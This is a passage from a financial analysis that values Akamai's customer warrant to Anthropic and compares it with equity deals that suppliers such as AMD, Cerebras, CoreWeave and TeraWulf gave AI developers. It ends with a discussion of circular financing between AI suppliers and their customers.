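- S is the current share price.
- K is the exercise price, $111.33.
- T is the number of years until the warrant expires.
- r is the yearly interest rate on a safe investment, such as a government bond, over the same period.
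- σ (sigma) is the volatility, a measure of how widely the share price tends to swing in a year. At 40%, a change of up to about 40% in either direction over a year would be fairly ordinary.
- N(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below x.

Take the closing price of $110.40 on 24 September, a life of seven years, a volatility of 40% and an interest rate of 4%. The last two are assumptions. Then d₁ is 0.786 and d₂ is −0.273, which makes N(d₁) 0.7840 and N(d₂) 0.3926. Paying $111.33 in seven years is equivalent to setting aside $84.14 now at 4% interest. The formula gives:

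110.40 × 0.7840 − 84.14 × 0.3926 = $53.52

Multiplied by 7,741,020 shares, this comes to about $414 million.

The right to buy a $110.40 share for $111.33 is worth nearly half as much as the share because Anthropic can pay later and can choose not to buy. If Anthropic had instead promised to buy one share for $111.33 in seven years, whatever happened, the promise would have been worth $26.26 to it, because it would get a $110.40 share for a payment worth $84.14 today. The other $27.26 of the warrant's value per share comes from being allowed to refuse if the shares do badly.

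On 9 November, with the shares at $81.34, the same promise would have been worth about minus $3. The right to refuse had risen in value to about $35, so the warrant was still worth $31.53 per share, or $244 million in total.

### How much the estimate depends on its inputs

The warrant's exercise price and life are known, and anyone can look up the share price. Volatility is harder to determine, since the formula uses the stock's volatility over the next seven years.

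Akamai's past share prices give a rough estimate of volatility. Wallace reports a low of $71.93 and a high of $165.45 for the year to 5 November. A formula that Michael Parkinson published in 1980 estimates volatility by dividing the natural logarithm of the ratio of high to low by about 1.67, or 50% for Akamai. One year's range is weak evidence, and this was a turbulent year in which Akamai signed by far its largest cloud contracts, so 40% may be a better long-run guess.

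The table shows the value of the whole warrant at three levels of volatility. All the values assume a 4% interest rate, and the November rows allow for the slightly shorter time left.

| Date and share price | 30% volatility | 40% volatility | 50% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September, close ($110.40) | $347 million | $414 million | $479 million |
| 24 September, after hours ($128.99) | $462 million | $530 million | $597 million |
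| 5 November ($77.84) | $167 million | $226 million | $281 million |
| 9 November ($81.34) | $184 million | $244 million | $300 million |

The interest rate affects the warrant's value less. At the 24 September close and 40% volatility, the warrant is worth $396 million at a 3% rate and $432 million at a 5% rate. The warrant's life has a larger effect. The same warrant with a five-year life would be worth about $350 million.

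The formula also ignores the new shares that exercising the warrant would create. Correcting for that dilution lowers the September estimate by only about 1%, or $5 million. A bigger weakness is the assumption that share prices move smoothly. Akamai's shares rose more than 26% in one evening in May and fell 9.4% on 5 November. Such sudden moves make any single volatility figure doubtful.

### Allowing for tranches that may never vest

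The $414 million is the warrant's value if all four tranches vest, which requires Anthropic to commit another $9 billion. At the 24 September close, the first tranche was worth $166 million and each of the others $83 million.

If Anthropic never expanded its order, it would have only the first tranche, worth $166 million on 24 September and $98 million on 9 November. If each later tranche had a one-in-three chance of vesting, the whole warrant would be worth $249 million on the first date and $146 million on the second. There is little evidence for choosing that probability. Akamai's 2028 revenue outlook leaves out further orders from Anthropic, but a cautious company might do that even if it considered them likely.

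Multiplying by a probability may undervalue the later tranches somewhat, because they are most likely to vest when they are worth most. Anthropic is more likely to order another $3 billion of computing when demand for AI is strong, and strong demand would probably lift Akamai's shares too. The order itself might also raise the share price, as the September announcement did.

In theory, waiting for a tranche to vest reduces its value to Anthropic only slightly, provided it vests before September 2033. Akamai pays no dividends, so Anthropic would normally do best to exercise the warrant just before it expires. Exercising earlier would mean paying sooner and giving up the choice not to buy. A cash takeover would be an exception, because it could end the warrant early.

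### The warrant as a discount

At the 24 September close, the first tranche amounted to a discount of about 1.4% on the $11.6 billion commitment that comes with it. Each later tranche amounted to about 2.8% of the $3 billion order that earns it.

By 9 November the figures had fallen to 0.8% and 1.6%. Anthropic could probably get a price cut of that size from another supplier, and its value wouldn't depend on Akamai's share price. But if Akamai's shares doubled, the discount would be much larger than either company had expected in September.

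### Why Akamai deducts the warrant from revenue

If a company sells a machine for $100 and gives the buyer $3 back, its revenue is $97. US accounting rules treat $3 of shares or warrants given to the buyer the same way, so the company reports $97 of revenue even though the buyer pays $100 in cash.

The normal rule does not cover equity exchanged for a separate product or service. If Akamai had issued the warrant in exchange for the use of Claude, for example, it would have recorded a purchase at a fair price. The reported terms tie the warrant only to Anthropic's payments and orders, so the normal rule should apply.

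Akamai would apply it in three steps.

1. It estimates the fair value of the warrant on the grant date, probably 18 September, when the exercise price and the other main terms were settled.
2. It decides which tranches it expects to vest.
3. It deducts the value of those tranches from revenue as it delivers the service they relate to.

Akamai chooses its own volatility and interest rate assumptions, so its fair value for the warrant may differ from the $414 million estimate. The valuation date also makes a small difference. With the same assumptions, the formula gives $420 million if the shares stood at exactly $111.33 on 18 September.

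On the $414 million estimate, the first tranche would reduce the revenue from the $11.6 billion contract by $166 million over seven years. In a year when Anthropic pays $1.7 billion, Akamai would report about $24 million less than that. The deduction would be very small relative to total revenue, which Akamai expects to exceed $7 billion in 2028, according to Lincoln.

It would have a larger effect on profit, because it would reduce revenue without reducing the cost of running the servers. Lincoln reports that Akamai expects an adjusted operating margin of about 30% on this year's large cloud contracts once they are fully under way. On $1.7 billion a year, that is a profit of $510 million, which the $24 million would reduce by almost 5%. The 30% may already allow for the warrant, or Akamai may leave the deduction out of its adjusted figures, as it does with the stock it gives employees.

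Akamai's employee stock compensation cost far more per quarter than the warrant's first tranche would. It was $146 million in the second quarter, nearly as much as the estimated value of the whole tranche, which Akamai would spread over seven years.

### Why the fall in the share price doesn't reduce the deduction

Akamai measures the warrant once, so later changes in the share price normally don't alter the deduction. The warrant's estimated value fell by $170 million between 24 September and 9 November, but Akamai can't add that decrease back to its revenue. If the shares stay below $111.33 until 2033, the warrant won't have diluted Akamai's shareholders, but the company will still have reported $166 million less revenue. The deduction will be much smaller than Anthropic's gain if the shares triple.

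This treatment applies if the warrant counts as equity. If its terms could force Akamai to pay Anthropic in cash, Akamai might have to book the warrant as a liability and revalue it every quarter. The resulting gains and losses would still appear outside revenue.

Changing the warrant's terms could also increase the deduction. Suppose Akamai had lowered the exercise price to $77.84 on 5 November to restore Anthropic's incentive to order more. Assuming 40% volatility, the warrant's value would have risen from $226 million to about $291 million. Akamai would have had to treat the extra $65 million as a further price reduction, to the extent that it expected the tranches to vest.

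### Later orders and the 2025 rule change

Akamai has to decide whether to deduct anything for the last three tranches before Anthropic places the orders that would vest them. In May 2025, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, clarified this in Accounting Standards Update 2025-04.

Companies had disagreed about how to classify a warrant that vests when a customer buys a certain amount. Some treated the purchases as a "service condition", like an employee's duty to stay in the job for four years. Under the rules, a company that did so could assume that every share would vest and correct the figure only when the customer missed its target. A supplier could therefore understate its revenue for years by deducting the value of shares it never expected to issue.

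The update classifies a target based on a customer's actual or potential purchases as a "performance condition". The supplier must estimate whether the customer will meet the target, and deducts the equity only if it considers meeting the target probable. The supplier also can no longer wait to see whether the customer misses a service condition.

Akamai must apply the update from 1 January 2027 and could choose to apply it earlier. Service under the September order should begin in late 2027, so the new rules will cover essentially all of the revenue.

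The first tranche requires only one payment under a signed contract, so Akamai almost has to treat it as probable. The others are harder to judge. If Akamai considers an expansion unlikely, it deducts nothing for that tranche at first. If Anthropic then signs a $3 billion order, Akamai would deduct about $83 million, most naturally from the new order's revenue, or about $12 million a year over seven years.

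The result is cruder than the probability-weighted value. Akamai would deduct nothing for a tranche with a 40% chance of vesting, even though that tranche has some value to Anthropic, and would deduct the full $83 million if the chance were 90%.

### Plug Power's negative revenue

These deductions can exceed a company's sales, as they did at Plug Power, a US maker of hydrogen fuel cells. In 2017 it gave Amazon and Walmart warrants for up to about 55 million shares each, most of which would vest as the two companies bought its products. In the last quarter of 2020, Plug billed its customers a little under $100 million but reported revenue of about minus $316 million, and its revenue for the whole year was also negative.

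On 31 December 2020, Plug waived the remaining conditions on Amazon's warrant, so all the unvested shares vested at once. Plug therefore deducted almost $400 million from that quarter's revenue instead of spreading the sum over years of sales.

The sum was so large because Plug's shares had risen roughly tenfold during 2020. The exercise price for the last part of Amazon's warrant also depended on the market price in late 2020. Plug hadn't fixed it in 2017, so the much lower value of that year didn't limit the deduction.

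Akamai is far less exposed than Plug, since it set the exercise price for every tranche in September 2026. Its warrant is also much smaller relative to the company. If Akamai had deducted the entire $414 million from its third-quarter revenue of $1.122 billion, it would still have reported about $708 million. It could face a smaller version of Plug's problem if it waived the requirement for $9 billion of further orders, because three tranches would then vest without any new revenue to absorb them. Those tranches were worth about $146 million at the share price of 9 November.

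### The effect on earnings per share

The warrant can lower Akamai's earnings per share in two ways. The deduction from revenue reduces profit, and new shares spread it across more shares.

At Akamai's adjusted tax rate of 19%, a $24 million deduction lowers annual profit by about $19 million, or 13 cents for each of the 150 million shares Akamai uses in its forecasts. For comparison, Lincoln reports that Akamai expects adjusted earnings of $6.47 to $6.68 a share in 2026.

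Companies estimate the second effect before anyone exercises, and report it in "diluted" earnings per share. For warrants they use the treasury stock method, which imagines that the holder exercises and that the company spends the cash on buying back its own shares at the average price for the period. Only the shares it can't afford to buy back count as new:

New shares = warrant shares × (1 − exercise price / average share price)

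At an average price of $140, Akamai would issue 7.74 million shares and receive $862 million, enough to buy back 6.16 million. The calculation would include the other 1.59 million, the same number Anthropic would receive in a net exercise at that price.

| Average share price | Shares added for the whole warrant | Increase on the second-quarter diluted count |
|---|---|---|
| $111.33 or less | None | None |
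| $128.99 | 1.06 million | 0.7% |
| $165.45 | 2.53 million | 1.6% |
| $222.66 | 3.87 million | 2.5% |

Even at $165.45, the highest share price of the past year, the warrant would have added 2.53 million shares and cut Akamai's adjusted third-quarter earnings only from $1.77 a share to about $1.74.

The warrant does not yet add any shares to the count Akamai uses to calculate earnings per share. A tranche counts only once Anthropic has met its condition, or would have met it if the quarter's end were the deadline. *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026) reports third-quarter earnings of $0.77 a share under standard accounting rules, a figure calculated without any shares from the warrant. The first tranche could enter the calculation in late 2027, if the average share price is above $111.33 by then.

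If Anthropic exercised the warrant, the assumed buyback would no longer apply, and Akamai would have to account for Anthropic's Series B shares in both basic and diluted earnings per share. Akamai would also have $862 million in cash, which it could use to buy back shares and prevent most of the dilution.

Akamai's convertible notes and employee stock already create more potential dilution than Anthropic's warrant. They account for most of the 9 million shares by which Akamai's diluted share count exceeded its basic count in the second quarter. In the same quarter, Akamai spent $894 million on contracts that offset dilution from new convertible notes. It also sold a separate set of warrants linked to those notes for $657 million in cash upfront, whereas Anthropic received its warrant as part of a computing contract.

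## Other suppliers that have given customers equity

Before Akamai issued its warrant, the chip designer AMD had issued two much larger ones, to OpenAI in October 2025 and to Meta in February 2026. Each gives the customer the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece. Smaller suppliers of chips, network parts and computing capacity have also given equity to large customers. Most of the equity that went to AI developers cost them nothing or close to it, whereas Anthropic would have to pay $111.33 a share. In that respect, its warrant is more like the ones Amazon gets from its parts suppliers than like OpenAI's.

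### AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta

AMD makes general-purpose processors and the Instinct line of graphics processors, which compete with Nvidia's for AI customers. On 5 October 2025, it signed a supply contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and issued the warrant. The companies count the chips by the gigawatts of electrical power they need. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

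According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the first tranche vests once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the whole warrant vests only if purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last tranche. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the vested shares.

OpenAI committed only to the first gigawatt, a sixth of the total. Anthropic's firm order is a larger share of its deal with Akamai, at $11.6 billion out of a possible $20.6 billion (56%). The text of AMD's warrant describes it as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign and an incentive to make "substantial purchases" afterwards.

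At the time, RTÉ put AMD's value at $267 billion and its share count at 1.62 billion, which works out to about $165 a share. The price had to more than triple before the last tranche could vest at $600.

Meta's warrant, issued on 23 February 2026, is nearly identical to OpenAI's. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the same number of shares, the same exercise price, the same six gigawatts and the same final share-price target of $600. Meta also made a binding commitment to only one gigawatt. The first tranche of Meta's warrant vests when AMD ships that gigawatt, while OpenAI's vests on delivery. Both warrants last five years, two fewer than Anthropic's. OpenAI's expires on 5 October 2030 and Meta's on 23 February 2031.

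Neither customer has to buy all the chips itself, because purchases by approved third parties also count. For example, a cloud company that bought AMD chips and rented them to OpenAI could help OpenAI earn its shares. Meta's terms are a little stricter, because a third party's purchase counts only if it is for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates.

AMD had 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). On that count, a customer that exercised its full warrant would own 8.9% of the company if the other exercised nothing, or about 8% if both exercised in full. These would be ordinary voting shares, so OpenAI and Meta could become two of AMD's larger voting shareholders, which Anthropic can't do at Akamai.

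One cent is legally about as close as AMD could come to giving new shares away. It is the par value of an AMD share, a nominal minimum set in the company's charter, and the warrant doesn't allow any adjustment that would take the exercise price below par.

### How much of AMD's warrants had vested by late 2026

No tranche had vested by 26 September 2026, the end of AMD's third quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD had started shipping its MI450 chips by then, and Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's earnings call, lists OpenAI and Meta among the customers already running the first server racks built around them. But a tranche requires a full gigawatt of chips, and the companies had only begun using them.

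On 23 November AMD registered 336,934,324 shares for resale, including all 320 million covered by the two warrants. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, reports that AMD did not expect either warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of 18 November, that is, before mid-January 2027. AMD plans to give guidance during 2027 on when the customers will meet the conditions. AMD had promised both customers registration rights, and the filing lets them sell to the public once they have shares, so it doesn't mean that a sale is close.

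The AMD shares that OpenAI and Meta could receive have become far more valuable. AMD closed at $453.46 on 23 November, so each warrant covered about $72.6 billion of stock. OpenAI's covered roughly $26 billion on the day it was signed. Either customer would pay $1.6 million to exercise its warrant in full. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, had said that the OpenAI agreement should bring in tens of billions of dollars of revenue. At the November share price, the warrant could return a large part of what OpenAI spends.

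AMD's share price has already passed the final target of $600 once. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reports that this happened during 2026 and took the company's value past $1 trillion. The last tranche did not vest, because neither customer had bought close to six gigawatts. AMD redacted the vesting schedule from the warrant it filed, so it is unclear whether the target now counts as met or whether the price has to be above $600 again when the purchases are complete. The redacted schedule also contains the size of each tranche, so Scott's description of the last one as the largest can't be checked against the filed text.

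The two warrants have already reduced AMD's reported profit, through a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, in the third quarter. AMD reported earnings of $1.46 a share, or $2.09 excluding this charge and other items. International Business Times describes the charge as a revaluation. Suppliers don't normally revalue warrants that count as equity, so AMD may be classifying at least part of these warrants as something else.

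### Terms that fill gaps in what is known about Akamai's warrant

AMD published most of OpenAI's warrant, and the text shows how two large companies settled several questions that remain open for Anthropic and Akamai.

If AMD ends the supply contract early because of a serious failure by OpenAI, the shares that OpenAI can't yet exercise are cancelled. The warrant is automatically exercised for the shares OpenAI has already earned, so it receives that stock on the day the contract ends. The warrant has no matching rule for a contract that ends because of AMD's failure. In that case OpenAI would keep the warrant until 2030, though it might struggle to meet the remaining purchase milestones.

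If AMD pays a dividend, the warrant also compensates OpenAI by covering more shares. If the stock traded at $450 and AMD paid $4.50 a share, the full warrant would grow from 160 million shares to about 161.6 million. Such a clause would matter little to Anthropic unless Akamai started paying dividends.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can choose a net exercise, in which it gives up some of its warrant shares to cover the exercise price instead of paying cash. At an AMD share price of $453.46, it would give up about 3,500 of its 160 million shares.

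AMD's shares carry votes, so acquiring them may require a merger notification under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The warrant allows for this: AMD doesn't have to deliver the shares until any waiting period under the Act is over. The stock Anthropic can buy is non-voting, so it should not require a notification.

OpenAI can transfer the warrant only within its own corporate group, with limited exceptions. One exception applies if OpenAI's lawyers can't rule out that owning so much AMD stock would make it an "investment company", a legal category for funds that brings heavy regulation. OpenAI may then transfer the warrant or the shares to outside investors. It may sell the shares more freely than the warrant, but it needs AMD's consent to knowingly sell to anyone on a confidential list of restricted buyers. It must also normally give AMD five business days' notice before transferring 10 million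 shares or more, except in ordinary sales on the market.

### Cerebras, CoreWeave and Amazon's suppliers

OpenAI also received a warrant from Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips and rents out computing that runs on them. The companies announced their contract in January 2026, initially for 750 megawatts of capacity, which press reports valued at more than $10 billion. The warrant lets OpenAI buy about 33.4 million shares at a tiny fraction of a cent each, and vests in full only if OpenAI takes two gigawatts. Like the shares in Anthropic's warrant, these carry no votes.

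CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, gave OpenAI shares rather than a warrant. In March 2025 OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion, and CoreWeave agreed to issue OpenAI $350 million of shares at its own stock market listing later that month. At the listing price of $40, this came to 8.75 million shares, less than 2% of the company. OpenAI did not have to reach any purchase milestone to keep them. The companies fixed the amount in dollars, so a lower listing price would have given OpenAI more shares. OpenAI was exposed to CoreWeave's share price only once it owned the shares. If the stock counts as a price cut, it was worth 2.9% of the contract's maximum value.

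Amazon has asked suppliers for warrants for years. The one it received from the fuel cell maker Plug Power led to Plug Power's negative revenue in 2020. In March 2025, Applied Optoelectronics, which makes optical parts for connecting servers, gave Amazon a warrant for about 7.9 million shares at about $23.70 each, roughly the price at which the stock had recently traded. One sixth of the warrant vested immediately. The rest vests as Amazon pays for up to $4 billion of products over ten years, though Amazon doesn't have to buy any.

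In February 2026 Astera Labs, which makes connection chips for AI servers, issued Amazon a similar warrant. It covers about 3.3 million shares at about $143 each and depends on purchases of up to $6.5 billion. Amazon would earn about half a million shares per billion dollars of purchases, nearly the same rate as Anthropic would earn on its later orders from Akamai, though the shares differ in value because the two companies' share prices differ. Both warrants have long terms and market-based exercise prices, and both give the customer more shares as it buys more. Akamai appears to have taken a type of warrant that Amazon's suppliers were already using and adapted it for an AI developer.

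### Google's warrants in TeraWulf

The data-center company TeraWulf has given Google warrants that look like a reward for being a customer but are payment for something else. In August 2025, TeraWulf leased space at its site in New York State to Fluidstack, a young cloud company. TeraWulf needed to borrow heavily to build the data center, and lenders could not be sure that such a new company would pay its rent for ten years.

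Google agreed to cover up to about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack failed to pay. In return, it received warrants for about 73 million TeraWulf shares, around 14% of the company, at a nominal price. Lenders to TeraWulf could then rely largely on Google's credit.

Google's warrants from TeraWulf resemble the premium on an insurance policy. They can't be a discount on Google's purchases, because Google did not have to buy any capacity from TeraWulf. If Fluidstack pays its rent for the whole lease, Google keeps the equity and pays nothing under the guarantee. If Fluidstack defaults, Google may owe a large sum when TeraWulf's shares are doing badly. Anthropic carries no comparable risk at Akamai, because it has not guaranteed anyone else's debts.

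### Anthropic's deal with AMD

Anthropic had also agreed to buy chips from AMD two months before it signed with Akamai. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) describes a purchase of up to two gigawatts and a potential equity investment of $5 billion. This seems to be an investment by AMD in Anthropic, whereas a customer warrant would let Anthropic buy AMD stock. AMD's November share registration fits that reading, because every share in it is for the OpenAI and Meta warrants or two acquisitions.

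According to Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, AMD planned to buy $1 billion of stock in Meta's share offering in October. Meta, an AMD customer, already held a warrant for AMD stock.

### The terms side by side

The percentages below show what the holder would own after receiving all the shares, with no other warrants exercised.

| Supplier and recipient | Maximum stake | Exercise price | What earns the shares | Votes and expiry | Size of the purchase |
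|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, Anthropic | 7.74 million shares, 5.1% | $111.33 | First payment under Project Plan 3, then further commitments of $3 billion each | No votes while Anthropic holds them; September 2033 | $11.6 billion committed, another $9 billion possible |
| AMD, OpenAI | 160 million shares, 8.9% | $0.01 | Chip purchases up to 6 gigawatts, and share-price targets up to $600 | Votes after exercise; 5 October 2030 | 1 gigawatt committed, another 5 possible |
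| AMD, Meta | 160 million shares, 8.9% | $0.01 | Chip purchases up to 6 gigawatts, and share-price targets up to $600 | Votes after exercise; 23 February 2031 | 1 gigawatt committed, another 5 possible |
| Cerebras, OpenAI | About 33.4 million shares | Almost zero | Capacity taken, up to 2 gigawatts | No votes | 750 megawatts at first, reportedly over $10 billion |
| CoreWeave, OpenAI | 8.75 million shares, under 2% | None | Signing the contract | Votes; no expiry, since OpenAI owns the stock | Up to $11.9 billion |
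| Applied Optoelectronics, Amazon | About 7.9 million shares, roughly 14% | About $23.70 | One sixth at signing, the rest as Amazon pays for products | Votes after exercise; March 2035 | Up to $4 billion, none committed |
| TeraWulf, Google | About 73 million shares, around 14% | Nominal | Guaranteeing Fluidstack's lease | Votes after exercise | None |

How generous a deal is depends less on the size of the stake than on the exercise price, the event required to earn the shares and any share-price target. Amazon's possible 14% stake in Applied Optoelectronics could turn out to be worth nothing, while OpenAI's holding of less than 2% in CoreWeave was worth $350 million from the start.

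### A market price or a penny

If Akamai had offered Anthropic the same 7,741,020 shares at one cent each, Anthropic would have paid $77,410 for stock worth about $855 million at the close on 24 September. The Black-Scholes estimate for the actual warrant on that date is $414 million, just under half that. Both figures assume that Anthropic earns every tranche.

A warrant with a penny exercise price works much like a rebate in shares, because the customer gets something valuable even if the supplier's stock falls. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat their warrant as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. If the exercise price is set at the market price, the customer gains only if the stock rises afterward.

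Akamai's shares fell within weeks, to $81.34 by 9 November. At that price, a warrant with an exercise price of a penny a share would have been worth $630 million, down 26%, while the estimated value of the actual warrant had dropped 41%, to $244 million.

A warrant for the same number of shares at a penny each would have been worth much more, so a fairer comparison keeps the starting value at $414 million. For that value, Akamai could have offered about 3.75 million shares at a penny each, or 2.5% of the company instead of 5.1%. The table shows what Anthropic would gain from each version if it exercised the warrant just before expiry.

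| Akamai share price at expiry | Actual warrant: 7.74 million shares at $111.33 | Same number of shares at one cent | 3.75 million shares at one cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $464 million | $225 million |
| $111.33 | $0 | $862 million | $418 million |
| $150 | $299 million | $1,161 million | $563 million |
| $250 | $1,073 million | $1,935 million | $938 million |

The actual warrant costs Akamai's other shareholders less than the smaller penny warrant would if the shares end below about $216, and more if they end above it. Akamai therefore gave up more of a very large rise in its share price in return for owing Anthropic nothing after a fall, which is a reasonable trade for a company about to spend $5.5 billion on equipment. A customer that mainly wanted to lower its computing bill would probably prefer the penny warrant.

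Akamai's first tranche, which goes with Anthropic's firm order, was worth about 1.4% of the $11.6 billion commitment at the market exercise price. CoreWeave gave OpenAI equity worth roughly twice as much per dollar of contract, measured at the start. If Akamai had set the exercise price at one cent, its first tranche would have been worth $342 million, or 2.9% of the commitment, almost exactly the proportion CoreWeave gave OpenAI.

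### Commitments or deliveries

More than a year after OpenAI signed with AMD, none of its AMD shares had vested. Under a schedule like the one Akamai uses for later orders, some would have vested each time OpenAI signed a new contract, before any chips arrived.

AMD's approach gives its shareholders more protection. If OpenAI runs out of money or can't find enough electricity after two gigawatts, it doesn't earn the shares that depend on the other four. The approach also gives OpenAI a reason to have buildings and power ready when the chips arrive. But OpenAI bears some of the risk of AMD's own delays, because it loses the right to any shares it hasn't earned by October 2030, even if AMD fell behind.

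Anthropic has that problem only with its first tranche, because it would earn the later ones on signing.

The choice also affects how much a supplier needs a clawback clause, which lets it take shares back. If a contract falls through, AMD can let OpenAI keep the shares it has earned, because AMD has already supplied the chips for which OpenAI earned them. Akamai would not have that assurance for the later tranches, so it would need a clawback clause more than AMD does.

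The warrant Applied Optoelectronics gave Amazon is the most favourable to the supplier, apart from the one-sixth of the shares that vested at signing, because the rest vest only as Amazon makes payments. This is easier to arrange when a customer orders parts as needed over ten years than in a seven-year computing contract with a seven-year warrant.

### Share-price targets

AMD's price targets are meant to protect existing shareholders from the effects of the one-cent exercise price. OpenAI can't earn the last tranche unless AMD's shares reach $600, up from about $165 when the warrant was signed.

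At that price the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. A warrant for the same number of shares, exercisable at the market price of $165, would be worth about $70 billion. So a penny warrant is less extravagant than it looks when the target is this far above the starting price, at least if the company succeeds.

The two designs yield very different amounts just above the target. Suppose Akamai had set Anthropic's exercise price at one cent and required Akamai's shares to reach $111.33 first. At $111 a share, Anthropic would get nothing from either that warrant or the real one. At $112, the real warrant would yield 67 cents a share, or about $5 million in all, while the penny warrant would yield almost the full $112 a share, or $867 million.

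The exact price test matters because Akamai's shares traded above $125 on 25 September, the day after it announced the contract. If one day above the target had been enough, Anthropic would have met the price condition by then, and the later fall in the share price would not have undone it. In November, Anthropic would still have been on course to buy $630 million worth of shares for one cent each, provided it met the purchase conditions. A test based on an average over several months would have been much harder to pass.

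Scott argues that AMD's existing shareholders are diluted only when AMD is also doing well. This is true on the day the share price reaches a target, but may not remain true. If a tranche vested at $600 and the shares then fell to $300, OpenAI could still buy them for a cent each, diluting investors who had bought near $600 and already lost half their money. If the exercise price were the $600 market price instead, OpenAI would have no reason to exercise after such a fall. Anthropic's warrant gives Akamai's shareholders that kind of protection, because the share price that counts is the one on the day Anthropic exercises.

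## Suppliers that invest in AI developers, and the charge of circular financing

Akamai's warrant could make a customer part-owner of its supplier. In AI computing, suppliers more commonly buy shares in their customers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $230 billion on computing from the two companies. Critics call such deals circular financing, meaning that suppliers and customers fund or own one another, so that money or equity flows back to its source.

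### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia makes most of the accelerators that AI companies use. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as those systems came into use. By early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI stock, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

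Nvidia has also put its credit behind OpenAI. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* describes up to $105 billion of credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. This works much like Google's guarantee of Fluidstack's rent at TeraWulf, in that Nvidia pays only if something goes wrong, but the sum at risk is larger than the investment Nvidia planned in 2025. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's backstop for OpenAI fell in August from $250 billion to under $120 billion.

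Nvidia has funded other companies besides OpenAI. According to its results, it spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times what it spent on stock other than its own in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

Amazon began funding Anthropic in 2023. It put in $8 billion through convertible notes, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, as Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports from Amazon's quarterly filing. InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Amazon committed up to $25 billion more, most of it dependent on milestones, and that Anthropic agreed at the same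 time to spend over $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years.

Google made a similar deal that month. Nolan (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and the rest dependent on milestones.

In a joint deal in November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic pays Microsoft for the capacity, and Nvidia gains when Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide it.

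Suppliers again bought shares in Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists seven that together paid $26 billion in a private sale alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). AMD paid $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $2.5 billion for the other three.

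Some of this money had already been promised. Google's $10 billion came out of the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it, leaving $10 billion. AMD's purchase counted toward an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. AMD is therefore buying stock in its customer, whereas its warrants for OpenAI and Meta let those customers buy stock in AMD.

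The memory-chip maker Micron had already invested in Anthropic's Series H, a private funding round earlier in 2026, along with its rivals Samsung and SK hynix, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A memory maker can profit from Anthropic's growth even when another company buys the chips. For example, Micron may receive some of what Akamai spends on memory for its Anthropic contract.

These suppliers hold a class of Anthropic stock that closely resembles the Series B shares in Akamai's warrant. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, and they generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic was thus familiar with this kind of share as an issuer, which may help explain why it accepted a warrant for similar shares from Akamai.

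The table compares what the largest investors have put into Anthropic with what Anthropic has promised to spend. The figures for Amazon and Google come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Supplier | Cash invested in Anthropic | Anthropic's spending commitment | Investment as a percentage of the commitment |
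|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 16% |
| Google | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 27% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, 2025 deal | Up to $15 billion | $30 billion | Up to 50% |
| Akamai, September 2026 contract | None under the warrant | $11.6 billion over seven years | 0% |

The percentages are rough because Amazon made some of its investments years before Anthropic signed the current commitment, and Anthropic could spend investors' money on anything, including salaries.

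### What critics say is wrong with these deals

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of stock in an AI developer, and the developer then buys $30 billion of chips from it. The chipmaker reports $30 billion of sales, though a third of the money was its own. The charge of circular financing makes three claims about such a case:

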